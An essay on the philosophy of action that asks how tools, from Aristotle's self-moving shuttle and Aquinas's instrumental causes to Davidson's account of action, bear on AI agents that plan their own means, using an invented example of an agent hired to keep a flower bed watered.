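# Tools in the philosophy of action, and what changes when a tool makes its own plans

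## What counts as an action and what counts as a tool

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as distinct from what merely happens to them. It asks what makes an event someone's action, how reasons and intentions explain it, and how much of what follows from a movement counts as something the person did. Tools matter to the subject because people use them for so much of what they do. When a surgeon cuts with a scalpel, we credit the cut to the surgeon. Philosophers have mostly treated tools in such cases as extending a person's action, while the person does the thinking.

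An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a given goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions. A person can give it a goal and let it choose the means, as people have long done with employees and friends but almost never with earlier tools such as scalpels. How well the older account of tools fits an AI agent depends on that account's assumptions about actions and users.

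### Doing something and having it happen

Much of the modern debate goes back to a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A woman's arm goes up when she raises it, but it can also go up because someone tickles her in her sleep. Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the arm's going up from her raising it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, philosophers commonly read this as asking what extra factor turns a movement into an action, though some deny that an action consists of a movement plus something else.

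In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Donald Davidson (2001) asks which events of an ordinary morning were actions. The sound of a violin woke him. He got up, washed, went downstairs, stumbled on the edge of a rug, and spilled his coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. Getting up and washing were things he did, while waking and stumbling happened to him. Grammar is a poor guide to the difference, since "I contracted malaria" has an active verb but doesn't describe an action, and "he coughed" could describe either an action or something that happened to him.

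Davidson concluded that a person is the agent of an event if and only if, under some description of what he did, he did it intentionally. Suppose a man deliberately tips out his cup. If he knows it holds coffee, he spills the coffee intentionally. If he thinks it holds tea, he spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still his action because it is the same event as emptying the cup, which he meant to do. If somebody jiggles his hand and the coffee spills, the spill is not his action, because he did not intend it under any description. Hamlet did not mean to kill Polonius, but he was the agent of that killing because it was the same event as killing the man behind the curtain, which he did mean to do. The test also covers mistakes such as misreading a sign, which nobody can do intentionally, because the person who misreads the sign is still reading it intentionally.

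According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception of action, intentional action is more basic than action in general, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Everyday talk is looser. Alvarez and Hyman point out in *Agents and their actions* that people also speak of oxygen rusting iron and of cleaning agents. Pacherie (2026) objects in *Agency* that a theory built on human intentional action has trouble giving a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. The standard conception works well enough for a human using a tool, but Pacherie's objection will matter when the candidate agent is software.

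The conception leaves open what makes an action intentional. The most widely held answer is the causal theory of action, which one can reject while keeping the conception. On Davidson's version, a person who acts for a reason has a "primary reason", which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property and a belief that this action, under the relevant description, has that property. This primary reason also causes the action. His argument for the causal part is that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, and believes he can get either at the barber's. Either desire, paired with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut, there must be some difference between the haircut pair and the soda pair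 that makes the first his reason for going, and Davidson held that only causation could be that difference.

Later causal theorists treated intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires. A person can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can get them clean, yet not go for years because she has not formed the intention to go. These mental states must also cause the action in the right way, a condition that has proved very hard to specify. Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains.

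The main rival to the causal theory comes from G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature it has at the time. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. The question does not apply if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that," so the agent's practical knowledge of what she is doing became central to Anscombe's account.

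### What makes something a tool

A tool, or instrument, is something an agent uses as a means to an end. The user is the human being whose end the tool serves. This definition is broad, and narrower ones exist.

Most of the careful work on the narrower definitions comes from the study of animals. In *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, Dani and Ramsey (2025) review half a century of attempts and find no consensus. They cite an earlier comparison of the best-regarded definitions, which found no criterion that all of them shared. The classical definitions do share a general structure, in which a user applies one object to affect another, so tool use always relates three items. A climber gripping a knob of rock handles it with great skill, but she doesn't use it to change another object, so on these definitions the rock is not a tool.

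The most influential current definition, from Robert Shumaker and colleagues, adds that the user must hold and directly manipulate the object, during use or before it, and must be responsible for orienting it properly. Under this definition, hunting with a spear or a bow counts as tool use, but hunting with a rifle does not, because the shooter never manipulates the bullet. Shumaker and colleagues class the rifle under "construction", together with nest building. Dani and Ramsey reply, reasonably, that shooting with a rifle is much closer to throwing a spear than to building a nest.

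Jon Dron, who researches learning and technology, draws a similar line in *Just a metatool?*, first for household machines and then for AI. He defines a tool as an object with a purpose that extends an actor's capabilities. The actor may perform organised actions with it, and these change something other than the tool. He counts a dish sponge as a tool but calls a dishwasher an appliance, because the machine manages the washing. He also excludes sheepdogs, a friend asked to pick up some shopping, and generative AI, which he would rather call a "metatool", something that uses tools to do our bidding.

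Dron's distinction between tools and appliances is real, but it is better left out of the definition of a tool. In Dron's example, a vacuum cleaner is an appliance because its motor sucks up the dirt, but the hose that a person points at the dirt is a tool, so the distinction divides a single machine. It is easier to call the whole machine a tool and then ask which parts of the work its user still does. A definition that required the user's hand would also decide, by wording alone, whether a tool can make plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* credits Randall Dipert with a further distinction, between an unaltered stone used for hammering and a stone shaped for hammering. That distinction concerns how things are made and has little bearing on what their users do.

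On the wide definition, a person can use a tool without handling it. A pacemaker is a hard case. After a surgeon implants it and a cardiologist programs it, it sends a small current to the heart whenever the beat lags, even while the patient sleeps. Nobody is manipulating it, but the patient keeps it for the sake of a steady heartbeat, and that is enough for use, just as people use mousetraps overnight and alarm clocks while asleep. Yet it would be strange to say that each paced beat is something the patient does. So a person can be using a tool while performing no action with it.

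A planning tool is a tool that forms its own plan for achieving a given end and selects the means. A thermostat is not a planning tool. The user picks a temperature, and the device compares the room with that setting and switches the boiler on or off. It corrects a process without help, but it does not select the means, because an engineer decided in advance that the boiler would heat a cold room.

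A guide dog comes closer to being a tool that makes its own plans. Faunalytics' *Let Me Lead* describes a dog finding the path along the pavement for a handler who wants to get to a coffee shop. The dog steers round a barricade and a low branch, sits at the kerb of a busy crossing and moves off when the traffic stops. Some definitions would exclude the dog from being a tool because it is alive, but Shumaker's definition includes the infants that macaques under attack sometimes hold in front of them as shields. A better reason to doubt that the dog is a tool is that it has to cooperate with its handler. In *Co-operative interactions between blind persons and their dogs*, Naderi, Miklósi and colleagues (2001) hold that leading a blind person succeeds only if dog and owner can synchronise their actions, which nobody does with a white cane. On the wide definition, the dog is still a tool because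 it is the handler's means of getting across town, but it can also be an agent.

The definition of a tool fails when it is applied to people. A friend who does the shopping is, in a thin sense, the means by which the food arrives, but "using" is an odd word for asking a favour, and whether it applies is not only a question about language.

### Four jobs for the user

When a carpenter planes a sticking door, she does four things that the plane does not. She sets the end, which is to make the door close. She works out the means, deciding that three millimetres have to come off the latch side and that a plane will do this better than a saw. She guides the process by watching the shavings and easing off where the grain begins to tear. She also knows what she is doing, and if someone asks, she can answer without investigating first that she is planing down the door.

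This classical division of labour between user and tool is a reconstruction from work on other questions. Few authors state it whole, perhaps because only the user could do these jobs when the tool was a plane or a pen. Davidson's primary reason combines a favourable attitude, which supplies the end, with a belief that the action will serve that end, which supplies at least a minimal view of the means. Guidance appears in Shumaker's requirement that the user orient the tool, and more generally in Harry Frankfurt's objection that causal theories look at what precedes an action and neglect what happens during it. The requirement that the user know what he is doing comes from Anscombe, and Davidson also thought an agent must know this under some description. Marx came closest to joining several of these pieces earlier, in *Capital Volume One*. He grants that a bee's cells put many architects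 to shame, but says that even the worst architect differs from the bee by first building the structure in imagination.

Using a tool requires fewer abilities than the human user in this picture has. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment with woodpecker finches, only some of which use tools in the wild. Researchers gave four problems to both the tool users and the non-users, and to a related species that uses no tools. They expected the tool users to solve the problems faster, but the tool users did no better on the tasks about physical objects and excelled in only one general learning task. An animal can evidently be good at using a tool without being especially good at working out the means to an end.

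The picture also doesn't require the user to plan every step ahead. *What is a Tool?*, a forum post about the concept, starts from the observation that people make plans with gaps in them, expecting to fill the gaps when they get there. A screwdriver is useful because many plans contain the gap "get the screw out", and the screwdriver makes it easy to fill. But the person holding the screwdriver still fills the gap, by finding the screw, seeing which way it turns, and stopping when it is out.

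### One flower bed, four arrangements

An invented example lets us reassign the jobs one at a time. A gardener wants the flowers in one bed to survive a dry August.

In the first version, a gardener uses a watering can. She decides when to water and how much, tilts the can, and moves it along when a puddle forms. In the second, she buys a sprinkler and a soil moisture sensor, and sets the sensor to open the valve whenever the reading falls below a level she has chosen. She has still picked the end and the means, but the sensor now makes the moment-to-moment corrections, and on any given afternoon she may not know whether the water is running.

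In the third version, she goes away for the month and asks a neighbour to keep the plants alive. She says nothing about cans or hoses. He may water in the evenings, put up a sheet for shade, or pay his daughter to do it, and she may not find out until afterwards, if at all. In the fourth, she gives the same request to an AI agent, along with 200 dollars to spend and access to her email and a payment card. In terms of the four jobs, the agent's position looks much like the neighbour's, because the gardener still sets the goal but has given up most of the other jobs. But the neighbour is a person who agreed to help and whom she could blame for dead flowers, and it is far from obvious that either is true of the software.

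The software is built around a language model, a program that computes a continuation for any text it receives and that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Ordinary software around the model gives it the gardener's request and a list of available operations, such as searching the web, sending an email or making a payment. The model then produces text, typically a rough plan followed by one operation to perform. The surrounding software performs the operation, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a closing report or the software reaches a limit on money, time or steps. For the flower bed, the first operation might be to look up the forecast, which shows nine days without rain. The next might be to order a timer for the garden tap. If the shop replies that it has none in stock,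 the software adds that reply to the text, and the next step may be an email offering a student in the same street ten dollars a visit to water the bed by hand.

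## Aristotle and Aquinas on instruments

While defending slavery in *Politics*, around 350 BC, Aristotle raised the idea of a tool that does its own work. Some sixteen centuries later, the theologian Thomas Aquinas, who knew Aristotle's work closely, developed a more exact theory of instruments to explain how the water of baptism could do something that only God has the power to do.

### The look-out man and the shuttle

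Aristotle thinks that someone managing a household, like a craftsman, needs the proper instruments for his work. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one, because "in the arts the servant is a kind of instrument". He calls a possession an instrument for maintaining life, and a slave a living possession who ranks above all the other instruments.

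Aristotle imagines that every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". His examples are the moving statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus and the self-moving tripods of the god Hephaestus. He says that if the shuttle that carries the thread across a loom could weave without a hand to guide it, chief workmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. At most this shows that a household without such machines needs workers. Aristotle has to argue separately that those workers may be slaves.

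Aristotle also separates production from action, which complicates his example of the self-moving shuttle. A shuttle is an instrument of production because using it makes something else, while a bed or a garment gives us only its use. He holds that life is action, so the household slave is an assistant in action. A self-moving shuttle would therefore replace the weaver's assistant but not the household slave. To replace the slave, the master would need an instrument of action that worked by itself, such as a bed that tidied itself.

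The instruments Aristotle imagines are also rather modest. Mutlu (2024), in *Aristoteles'te Bir Automaton Olarak Köle*, a Turkish study of the slave as an automaton, compares two of Hephaestus's inventions in Homer's *Iliad*. The tripods roll to the gods' assembly and back on golden wheels, while the golden maidens who attend Hephaestus have minds and voices and have learned their work from the immortals. Aristotle mentions the tripods but not the maidens. His word "anticipating" does suggest a more capable instrument, since acting before an order would require it to register what its owner was going to want, but he doesn't pursue the idea.

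### Who deliberates

Before anyone guides a shuttle, somebody has to decide to weave, and Aristotle describes how people make such decisions in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. "We deliberate not about ends but about means," he writes. A doctor, for example, takes healing as given and asks how to bring it about. If several means would work, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks how to bring that about in turn, and continues until he reaches something he can do himself. Aristotle compares this to analysing a geometrical construction, where the last step one finds is the first to carry out. If the doctor finds that a step is impossible, for instance because it requires money he cannot get, he gives up the search.

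A woman who wants a warm cloak by winter might reason that a cloak takes cloth, cloth takes weaving, weaving takes wool, and there is wool in the chest across the room. She then stops deliberating and opens the chest. Aristotle calls the result of her deliberation a choice, which he defines as "deliberate desire of things in our own power".

In this search, Aristotle says, we think about instruments, sometimes asking which to use and sometimes how to use them. Other people take a larger part by helping us deliberate about important questions, where we call on them because we distrust our own judgement. Whatever our friends can do for us also counts in a sense as possible through our own efforts, "since the moving principle is in ourselves". So he has no objection to sharing deliberation, at least among friends and advisers.

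Aristotle holds that master craftsmen are wiser than manual workers because they know the reasons for what they do, and that their ability to teach is a sign of this knowledge. Manual workers, he says, act without knowing what they are doing, as fire burns, except that fire burns by nature and the workers act from habit. In the household, he assigns foresight to the master and the physical work to the slave. In a later chapter of *Politics*, he writes that the slave has "no deliberative faculty at all", that a woman has it but without authority, and that a child has it in an immature form.

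Aristotle therefore does not expect even his living instrument, the slave, to deliberate. The slave can move without a push, understand an order and follow the reasons behind it. Aristotle criticises people who would give slaves only commands, because he thinks slaves need admonition even more than children do. But on this theory the slave cannot work out for himself which action would achieve an end. Aristotle thus divides labour between two classes of human beings, master and slave, much as it is divided between a carpenter and her plane.

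The claim is false. The people whom the Greeks enslaved could deliberate just as their owners could, and no human group fits the description. Some of Aristotle's own remarks are hard to reconcile with it. He says that the master need only know how to order what the slave must know how to execute, which implies that the slave has most of the practical knowledge. He adds that owners who can afford it have stewards to run the household while they pursue philosophy or politics. A steward running a house for an absent owner must work out many of the means himself.

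Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, also rejects the theory outright, but asks what Aristotle could have believed, given what he knew. Aristotle counted non-Greeks as natural slaves, yet he credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and could hardly have overlooked the planning behind the Persian invasion of Greece. Heath concludes that Aristotle was denying natural slaves something narrower than reasoning in general. On this reading, a natural slave can solve technical problems and even plan the steps towards a single moral goal, but cannot fit such plans into a view of how to live well overall. For example, he might see a hungry man and some food, and work out that handing over the food would help. Someone who deliberates in the fuller sense would also consider that the food belongs to somebody else, and look for another way to help.

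Heath cites Richard Kraut, who disagrees and thinks the theory also denies natural slaves technical deliberation. The dispute affects how far Aristotle's living instrument is from a planning tool. On Heath's reading, the instrument could work out how to build a pyramid, but someone else would have to decide whether it was worth building. Heath's reading fits better with what Aristotle knew about other peoples, though it requires reading "at all" as shorthand.

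Scholars also disagree about what led Aristotle to the theory. Schofield's *Ideology and Philosophy in Aristotle's Theory of Slavery* quotes Pierre Pellegrin's remark that nobody doubts the theory's ideological function, in Marx's sense. Schofield defines an ideology as a set of ideas biased towards some group's interests, which people hold because of those interests or their social position and not because of the arguments for it. He sees why people suspect Aristotle of this, since the theory presents an arrangement that served the masters as natural and good for both sides, and it seems to clash with Aristotle's own psychology. But he concludes, to his surprise, that the theory is not ideological to any interesting extent, partly because Aristotle does not reach it by his usual method of refining common opinions.

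Heath points out that Schofield still gives an ideological explanation for Aristotle's assumption that most of the slaves around him were natural slaves. That is a large concession, because a theory of natural slavery that fitted nobody would have justified no actual slavery. Heath himself offers a more psychological explanation, which is that people look for confirmation of what they already believe and mistake the effects of someone's situation for traits of character. He cites an experiment in which people's places in a hierarchy biased how others judged their traits, even though the participants knew the places had been assigned at random. Owners who mostly saw slaves carrying out orders could easily have concluded that slaves were incapable of anything else. Serving as an instrument is thus poor evidence that someone cannot plan, and philosophers now commonly allow that one agent can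 use another as an instrument.

### The axe and the couch

Aquinas wanted to explain how water and spoken words could cause grace. Some theologians held that they don't, and that God simply gives grace when people use the sacraments. They compared a sacrament to a lead coin whose bearer receives a hundred pounds only because the king has ordered it. In *The sacraments' principal effect, which is grace*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas objected that this view would make the sacraments mere signs. He looked for a way they could be real causes without being equal to God.

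Aquinas distinguishes principal causes from instrumental causes. A principal cause works by the power of its own form, meaning the nature or quality that makes it what it is, and its effect resembles it. Fire, being hot, makes other things hot. An instrumental cause works only through the motion that a principal cause gives it, so the effect resembles the principal cause rather than the instrument. A finished couch, for example, resembles "the art which is in the craftsman's mind" rather than the axe used to make it.

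The axe nevertheless has an action of its own, which is to cut, and it cuts because it is sharp. It also makes a couch by cutting, but only as the instrument of the craftsman's art. Gloria Frost's *What is Instrumental Causation?* explains the same structure with a saw and a house. While the builder moves the saw, it shares in his power to build, and his idea of the house is in a way present in it. When he stops, the saw is as sharp as before but can no longer build anything. Frost stresses that the saw does more than transmit the builder's power, since he chose it over a hammer for its own ability to cut. Masterson's encyclopedia article *Instrumental Causality* adds that an instrument limits what its user can achieve. A musician cannot produce violin music on a piano, for example.

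Aquinas attributes the whole couch to both the axe and the craftsman, instead of attributing the cuts to one and the design to the other. *How the Same Effect is from God and from a Natural Agent*, a chapter of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, answers the objection that if God produces the whole of a natural effect, nothing remains for nature to produce. Aquinas replies that God and nature each produce the whole effect, but in different ways, just as we credit a whole piece of work to the instrument and also to the person using it. Unlike two people who each paint half a fence, the axe and the craftsman make no part of the couch separately.

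Aquinas also describes another kind of subordinate cause, the secondary cause. According to Frost's *Efficient Causes Which Act through Another Cause's Power* (2022), neither an instrument nor a secondary cause can act unless a higher cause exercises its power, but an instrument serves the end of the principal cause, while a secondary cause acts for an end of its own. Heat is an instrument when a living body uses it to nourish itself. Earthly causes in general, which Aquinas believed to act through the power of the heavenly bodies, are secondary causes. Masterson draws a related distinction based on the kind of power the subordinate cause has. Something with a permanent and complete power is a principal agent, even if it depends on a higher cause, whereas an instrument as such has only a passing and incomplete power.

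Aquinas calls people who serve others instruments only in a loose sense of the word. In the strict sense, an instrument, such as a saw, has no source of motion in itself. In the loose sense, an instrument is anything that moves something else because another has moved it, which leaves room for free will. A priest who baptises is an instrument in this loose sense. Pouring water over someone could be for washing, health or fun, so something has to determine its purpose. In *Whether the minister's intention is required for the validity of a sacrament?*, from the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that the motion a user gives a lifeless instrument takes the place of an intention, but a priest moves himself, so he must intend to do what Christ and the Church do.

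Aquinas treats the slave in the same way, which conflicts with Aristotle's statement that slaves cannot take counsel. In *Whether prudence is in subjects, or only in their rulers?*, he replies that a slave takes counsel as a rational animal, though not as his master's instrument. He explains in *Of The Subjective Parts Of Prudence* that, unlike a stone that is pushed, a slave who is commanded moves himself by his own free will and has to direct himself in obeying. This improves on Aristotle by turning a claim about what certain people can do into one about their role. But Aquinas did not reject the original claim. *The Christological Prudence of the Natural Slave* (McCuskey, 2024) argues that he endorsed the idea of the natural slave in his commentary on the *Politics*, and that this damaged his account of prudence.

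### An instrument that knows what a couch is

Aristotle's account easily covers a weaver who sets up a pattern, starts a shuttle that moves by itself, and goes to lunch, because the weaver has still done the deliberating even though no hand guides the shuttle. Aristotle said that chief workmen with such shuttles would need no servants, but he did not say that weaving would need no chief workmen.

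Aquinas's account needs a slight extension to cover this loom. As the account requires, the shuttle carries the thread by its own action, and the cloth resembles the pattern in the weaver's mind. But nobody moves the shuttle while the weaver is at lunch, and on Aquinas's view it has the power to make patterned cloth only while the weaver moves it. Frost points out that for Aquinas the moving need not be bodily, since a king moves his servant by a command, so perhaps setting and starting the loom is enough. Even then, the pattern stays in the loom after the weaver leaves, much as sharpness stays in an axe.

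An instrument that understands the plan of the couch is harder to classify, and much depends on who made the plan. If the craftsman made it and the instrument follows it with understanding, the instrument is in the position Aristotle gave the slave, who can apprehend reasoning that he did not produce. The couch still resembles the craftsman's art. If the craftsman asks only for an oak couch for two by Friday, and the instrument designs the frame, chooses the joints and decides the order of the cuts, the instrument is a planning tool.

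A tool that makes its own plans does what Aristotle's doctor does, taking an end as given and searching backwards for the means. The tool did not choose its end, but on Aristotle's account nobody deliberates about ends, so that alone does not separate it from a human deliberator. If the tool lacks anything, it is the desire in "deliberate desire". It no longer meets the condition that an instrument does not deliberate, unless Heath is right that Aristotle meant only deliberation about how to live.

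Two parts of Aquinas's account fail when the instrument makes its own plans. The first is the likeness between the couch and the craftsman's art. The couch resembles the craftsman's idea in being made of oak and seating two, but it resembles the instrument's plan in almost everything else a joiner would care about. The second is the instrument's borrowed power. The instrument could design couches before the craftsman asked and will still be able to next week. The craftsman may not even know how to make a couch, in which case he had no such power to lend. The instrument still starts when he tells it to and works for his end.

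"Secondary cause" therefore describes the instrument's power better and its end worse. The power to plan is lasting and its own, but the couch is what the craftsman wanted. A defender of the label could argue that Aquinas counts even plants, which have no thoughts, among earthly causes. If a vine can have an end of its own, perhaps a machine that works steadily towards a couch can too. But a vine doesn't change its end on request, whereas the machine will make a wardrobe next if someone asks for one. Aquinas's nearest match is the priest or the servant, who plans for himself and adopts another's end by intending to. We can't determine from his theory of causes whether software can do this.

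The AI agent looking after the flower bed raises a further difficulty. According to Aquinas, a higher cause can give a lower one its power, preserve that power, or apply it to action. A workman often only applies a tool to action, without having given it its form. The gardener also only applies the agent, while its developers gave it the ability to plan and whoever runs the computers preserves that ability. The watering plan does not come from the art in her mind, and it can hardly come from the art in the developers' minds, since they know nothing about her flower bed.

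Aquinas also noticed that giving advice can reverse a ranking. "He who gives counsel rules him who takes it," he writes in *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of the *Summa contra Gentiles*, and he cites the proverb that a wise servant shall be master over foolish sons. If the AI agent messages the gardener to buy shade cloth on Saturday and peg it over the bed, and she does, she is carrying out the instrument's plan, though the end is still hers.

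## How a tool's effects become things the user did

Aquinas credited the whole couch to the craftsman and also to the axe. Twentieth-century philosophers of action mostly credited the craftsman alone. On their accounts, the craftsman moves his arms, and we describe what he did by mentioning the effects of those movements, as when we say that he cut the wood or made a couch. The axe matters because without it the same movements would have had hardly any effects worth mentioning.

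### From the wrist to the flower bed

The gardener with the watering can turns her wrist. The can tips, water runs out, and the soil around the flowers gets wet, as does a cat asleep under the lavender. We can say that she watered the bed by tipping the can, and tipped the can by turning her wrist. We can also say that she soaked the cat. But she did nothing else in order to turn her wrist.

Arthur Danto introduced the term "basic action" in 1963 for actions like this one. *Basic action*, in A Companion to Metaphysics, defines an action as basic if no other action by the same agent ever causes it. David Pears, in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, lists three faults in the definition. A man who puts his razor on a high shelf on Monday causes himself to reach up for it on Tuesday, yet reaching up is still basic. If he lifts his right arm with his left hand, the left hand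 causes the right arm to move, but that movement is not an action in its own right. And someone in an audience who raises a hand to ask a question does not cause a separate signal, because the raised hand counts as the signal by convention. Defining a basic action as one that an agent does not do by doing something else avoids these problems.

Davidson calls such actions primitive and argues that they are all bodily movements, if we count standing still as a movement and set aside awkward cases such as deciding. Tying shoelaces looks like a counterexample. Most people cannot say how their fingers move when they tie them, and could not make the same movements without the laces, so the laces seem to belong to the primitive action. Davidson answers that people do know how they move their fingers under one description, "in just the way required to tie my shoelaces". The description is trivial,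 but it picks out only a bodily movement.

Pears discusses a harder case, from Alvin Goldman. A practised typist hits the S key but could not say which finger he used. If basic actions must be intentional, his basic action seems to be typing the S, which involves the typewriter. But if they must be bodily movements, he seems not to have performed his basic action intentionally. Pears replies that the typist does move the finger intentionally, but with a general intention to make whatever movement will produce an S. His only specific intention is to type the letter.

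Frederick Stoutland rejected the idea of a movement followed by effects. In a passage posted on Leiter Reports (2011), he denies that hammering consists in causing a hammer to move. He takes hammering, skiing and writing to be bodily movements that extend beyond the body. This is plausible for a hammer in a practised hand, but much less so for a sprinkler that comes on while its owner is asleep. Davidson's picture is the better place to start for tools that run by themselves.

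### One action under many descriptions

Joel Feinberg noticed in "Action and Responsibility" (1965) that we can shrink the description of an act to a minimum or stretch it to include the act's effects, which he called the accordion effect. In Davidson's example, a man moves his finger and so flicks a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler. The man therefore alerted the prowler, even if he didn't know anyone was there. He only needed to move his finger intentionally, just as the man who tipped out his cup didn't need to intend to spill coffee.

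Davidson thought that only agents have their deeds extended in this way. If Jones hits a ball with a bat and the ball breaks a window, Jones has broken the window. We don't say that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement was one of the causes. We do say that the ball broke it, but this is shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. The bat, like the watering can used to wet a flower bed, is among the causes of the result but hasn't done anything.

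Davidson argues that the gardener performed only one action, and that it did not go on until the soil was wet. His example is a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If killing the king were a different action from moving her hand, we would have to say how the two are related. Moving her hand can't have caused her to kill him, because it was already enough to cause his death and left her with nothing more to do. The killing also did not go on until the king died, because to kill someone is to do something that causes his death, and she had done that once she had poured the poison.

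On this view, the action stays the same when we extend its description to include more of its effects. Davidson concludes that bodily movements are all the actions there are, and that "the rest is up to nature". In a note added in 1979, he warned that this remark is misleading out of context. Moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body, but his argument is meant to show that it isn't. He accepted that people water gardens and build dams. The gardener's watering of the bed is her turning of the wrist, described by what it caused.

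A tool therefore adds effects, and through them new descriptions of what the user did, but no new action. It may need preparation, as when the gardener fills the can, and Davidson allows that such preparations are separate actions. Once the can is full, she only has to move her body to water the bed. Similarly, a digger driver only has to pull a lever to bring down a wall.

The view has an odd result when effects come late. If the gardener opens a slow drip valve on Monday and the water reaches the roots on Thursday, her action was over on Monday, so she seems to have watered the roots three days before they got wet. Davidson knew the puzzle from cases in which a poisoning victim dies long afterward, and he eventually abandoned his first solution and proposed another. The gap is harmless with a watering can, where it lasts about a second, but it becomes more conspicuous the longer a tool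 keeps working after its user stops.

### Goldman's separate acts

Goldman took the opposite view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), holding that turning the wrist, tipping the can and watering the bed are different acts, however closely connected. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of course notes, gives his main arguments. One relies on the principle that if two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Suppose John's piano playing wakes Smith and sends Jones to sleep. It seems true that John's playing the piano caused Smith to wake, but false that his putting Jones to sleep did. If so, the playing and the putting to sleep are different acts. Another argument is that the gardener waters the bed by tipping the can but does not tip the can by watering the bed. No act can stand in such a one-way relation to itself, so the tipping and the watering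 must be different acts.

A follower of Davidson can answer the argument about the piano by accepting the strange sentence "John's putting Jones to sleep woke Smith." Putting Jones to sleep consisted in playing the piano, and the playing woke Smith, so the sentence is true even though nobody would say it. I find that most of these arguments rely on the fact that nobody would say something, and ordinary usage does not settle how many actions there are.

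Goldman has to explain how the acts are connected, and he calls the connection "generation". Flicking a switch causes the light to go on, and so generates the act of turning on the light, but it does not cause that act. Other acts are generated through conventions, as when moving a chess piece is checkmating an opponent, or through some further fact, as when jumping eighteen feet is outjumping a rival who managed fifteen. Others only add detail to the original act, as running at a certain speed does to running. A gardener using a hose during a hosepipe ban can generate all four kinds of act, in the same order, by watering the bed, breaking the ban, using more water than her neighbour, and watering at eight in the morning.

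Kelley (2022), in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action*, describes one intermediate position, Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that the smaller doings are components of a composite action. The choice between these views matters less for tools than one might expect, because Goldman and Davidson both attribute what happens to the gardener and not to the can, though Goldman counts several acts and Davidson counts one act under several descriptions.

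### The person in the story

Colin McGinn argues in *Action and Trying* that Davidson drew the line between the agent and nature in the wrong place. A paralysed patient who tries and fails to move her arm has also been stopped by nature, since her body is part of it. McGinn concludes that we never do more than try. But if moving an arm doesn't count as something we do because it depends on nature, trying shouldn't count either, because it depends on a working brain. McGinn himself grants that the will is part of nature. His argument does show that the skin is not a very important boundary, which helps explain why a tool's effects can be as much a person's doing as the movements of her own limbs.

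Jennifer Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, raises a more serious objection to the version of the causal theory that identifies actions with bodily movements, which she calls the standard story. She accepts that actions are events which we describe by their effects, but denies that a chain of mental states and movements amounts to a person doing something, because the chain leaves out the person. A driver who brakes brings the car to a halt. The movement of the driver's foot is something the driver produces, and isn't itself an action.

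Hornsby thinks agents cause the effects of their actions, rather than causing the actions themselves as an extra link at the start of the chain. The driver causes the car to stop, and a tea drinker who puts down her cup causes it to be on the table. Both rely on knowing what their movements will lead to, and the gardener also uses her knowledge that a tipped can pours. Davidson could agree with much of this, since he also thought that saying an agent causes her own action explains nothing, and he admitted that he could not analyse the relation between agent and action without mentioning intention.

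Hornsby's other examples count more strongly against the idea that we only ever move our bodies. Someone who decides against a chocolate and leaves her hand where it is has done something intentionally, and so has someone who lets the telephone ring. Neither has moved, and Hornsby argues that in such cases no event is the person's doing the thing. Tools that run by themselves produce many cases like these. A gardener who sees from her window that the sprinkler is on, and stays in her chair because the bed looks dry, is intentionally letting it water the flowers.

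### Another person in between

The accordion effect becomes doubtful when the effects pass through somebody else's decision. Davidson gives an example in a footnote, in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally. Nobody would say that Jones shot Clifford, and people may disagree about whether Jones killed him. Davidson wants to keep his formula that an agent causes whatever his actions cause. He suggests that anyone who denies that Jones caused the death could say that, in such cases, a cause of a cause need not cause the result.

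In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré drew on how lawyers and ordinary speakers trace consequences. They argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal chain, if that person means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die when a stranger pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. On their view, the stranger caused the forest fire, but the man with the cigarette would have caused it if an ordinary breeze had revived the flames. Hart and Honoré treated persuading and ordering separately. Someone who acts on a request acts because of it, but they thought that giving a person a reason is a different relation from causing an event.

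Feinberg replied in "Causing Voluntary Actions" that one person's conduct can cause another's voluntary act, in the ordinary sense of "cause". He argued that the more expectable a piece of human behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less it does to break the causal chain. If someone scatters banknotes over a busy pavement and a crowd blocks the road, he caused the obstruction, although everyone who bent down for a note did so freely.

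Feinberg seems right about causing, but Hart and Honoré's principle still explains why so many verbs don't apply to someone who acts through a second agent, which Feinberg's reply does not address. "Shoot" describes how a death came about as well as the fact that it did, and Jones did not bring the death about in that way. Kelley makes the general point that another person's laughter cannot be my action, however much control I have over it, because I have to be the one acting in any action of mine. I may have caused him to laugh, and making him laugh may be something I did, but the laughing is still his.

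### Results reached by the wrong route

An effect can also fail to count as something the agent did intentionally even when no one else intervenes. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man intended to kill the victim and, by the accordion effect, did kill him. Yet few people would say he killed him intentionally, because the intended result came about by a deviant causal chain.

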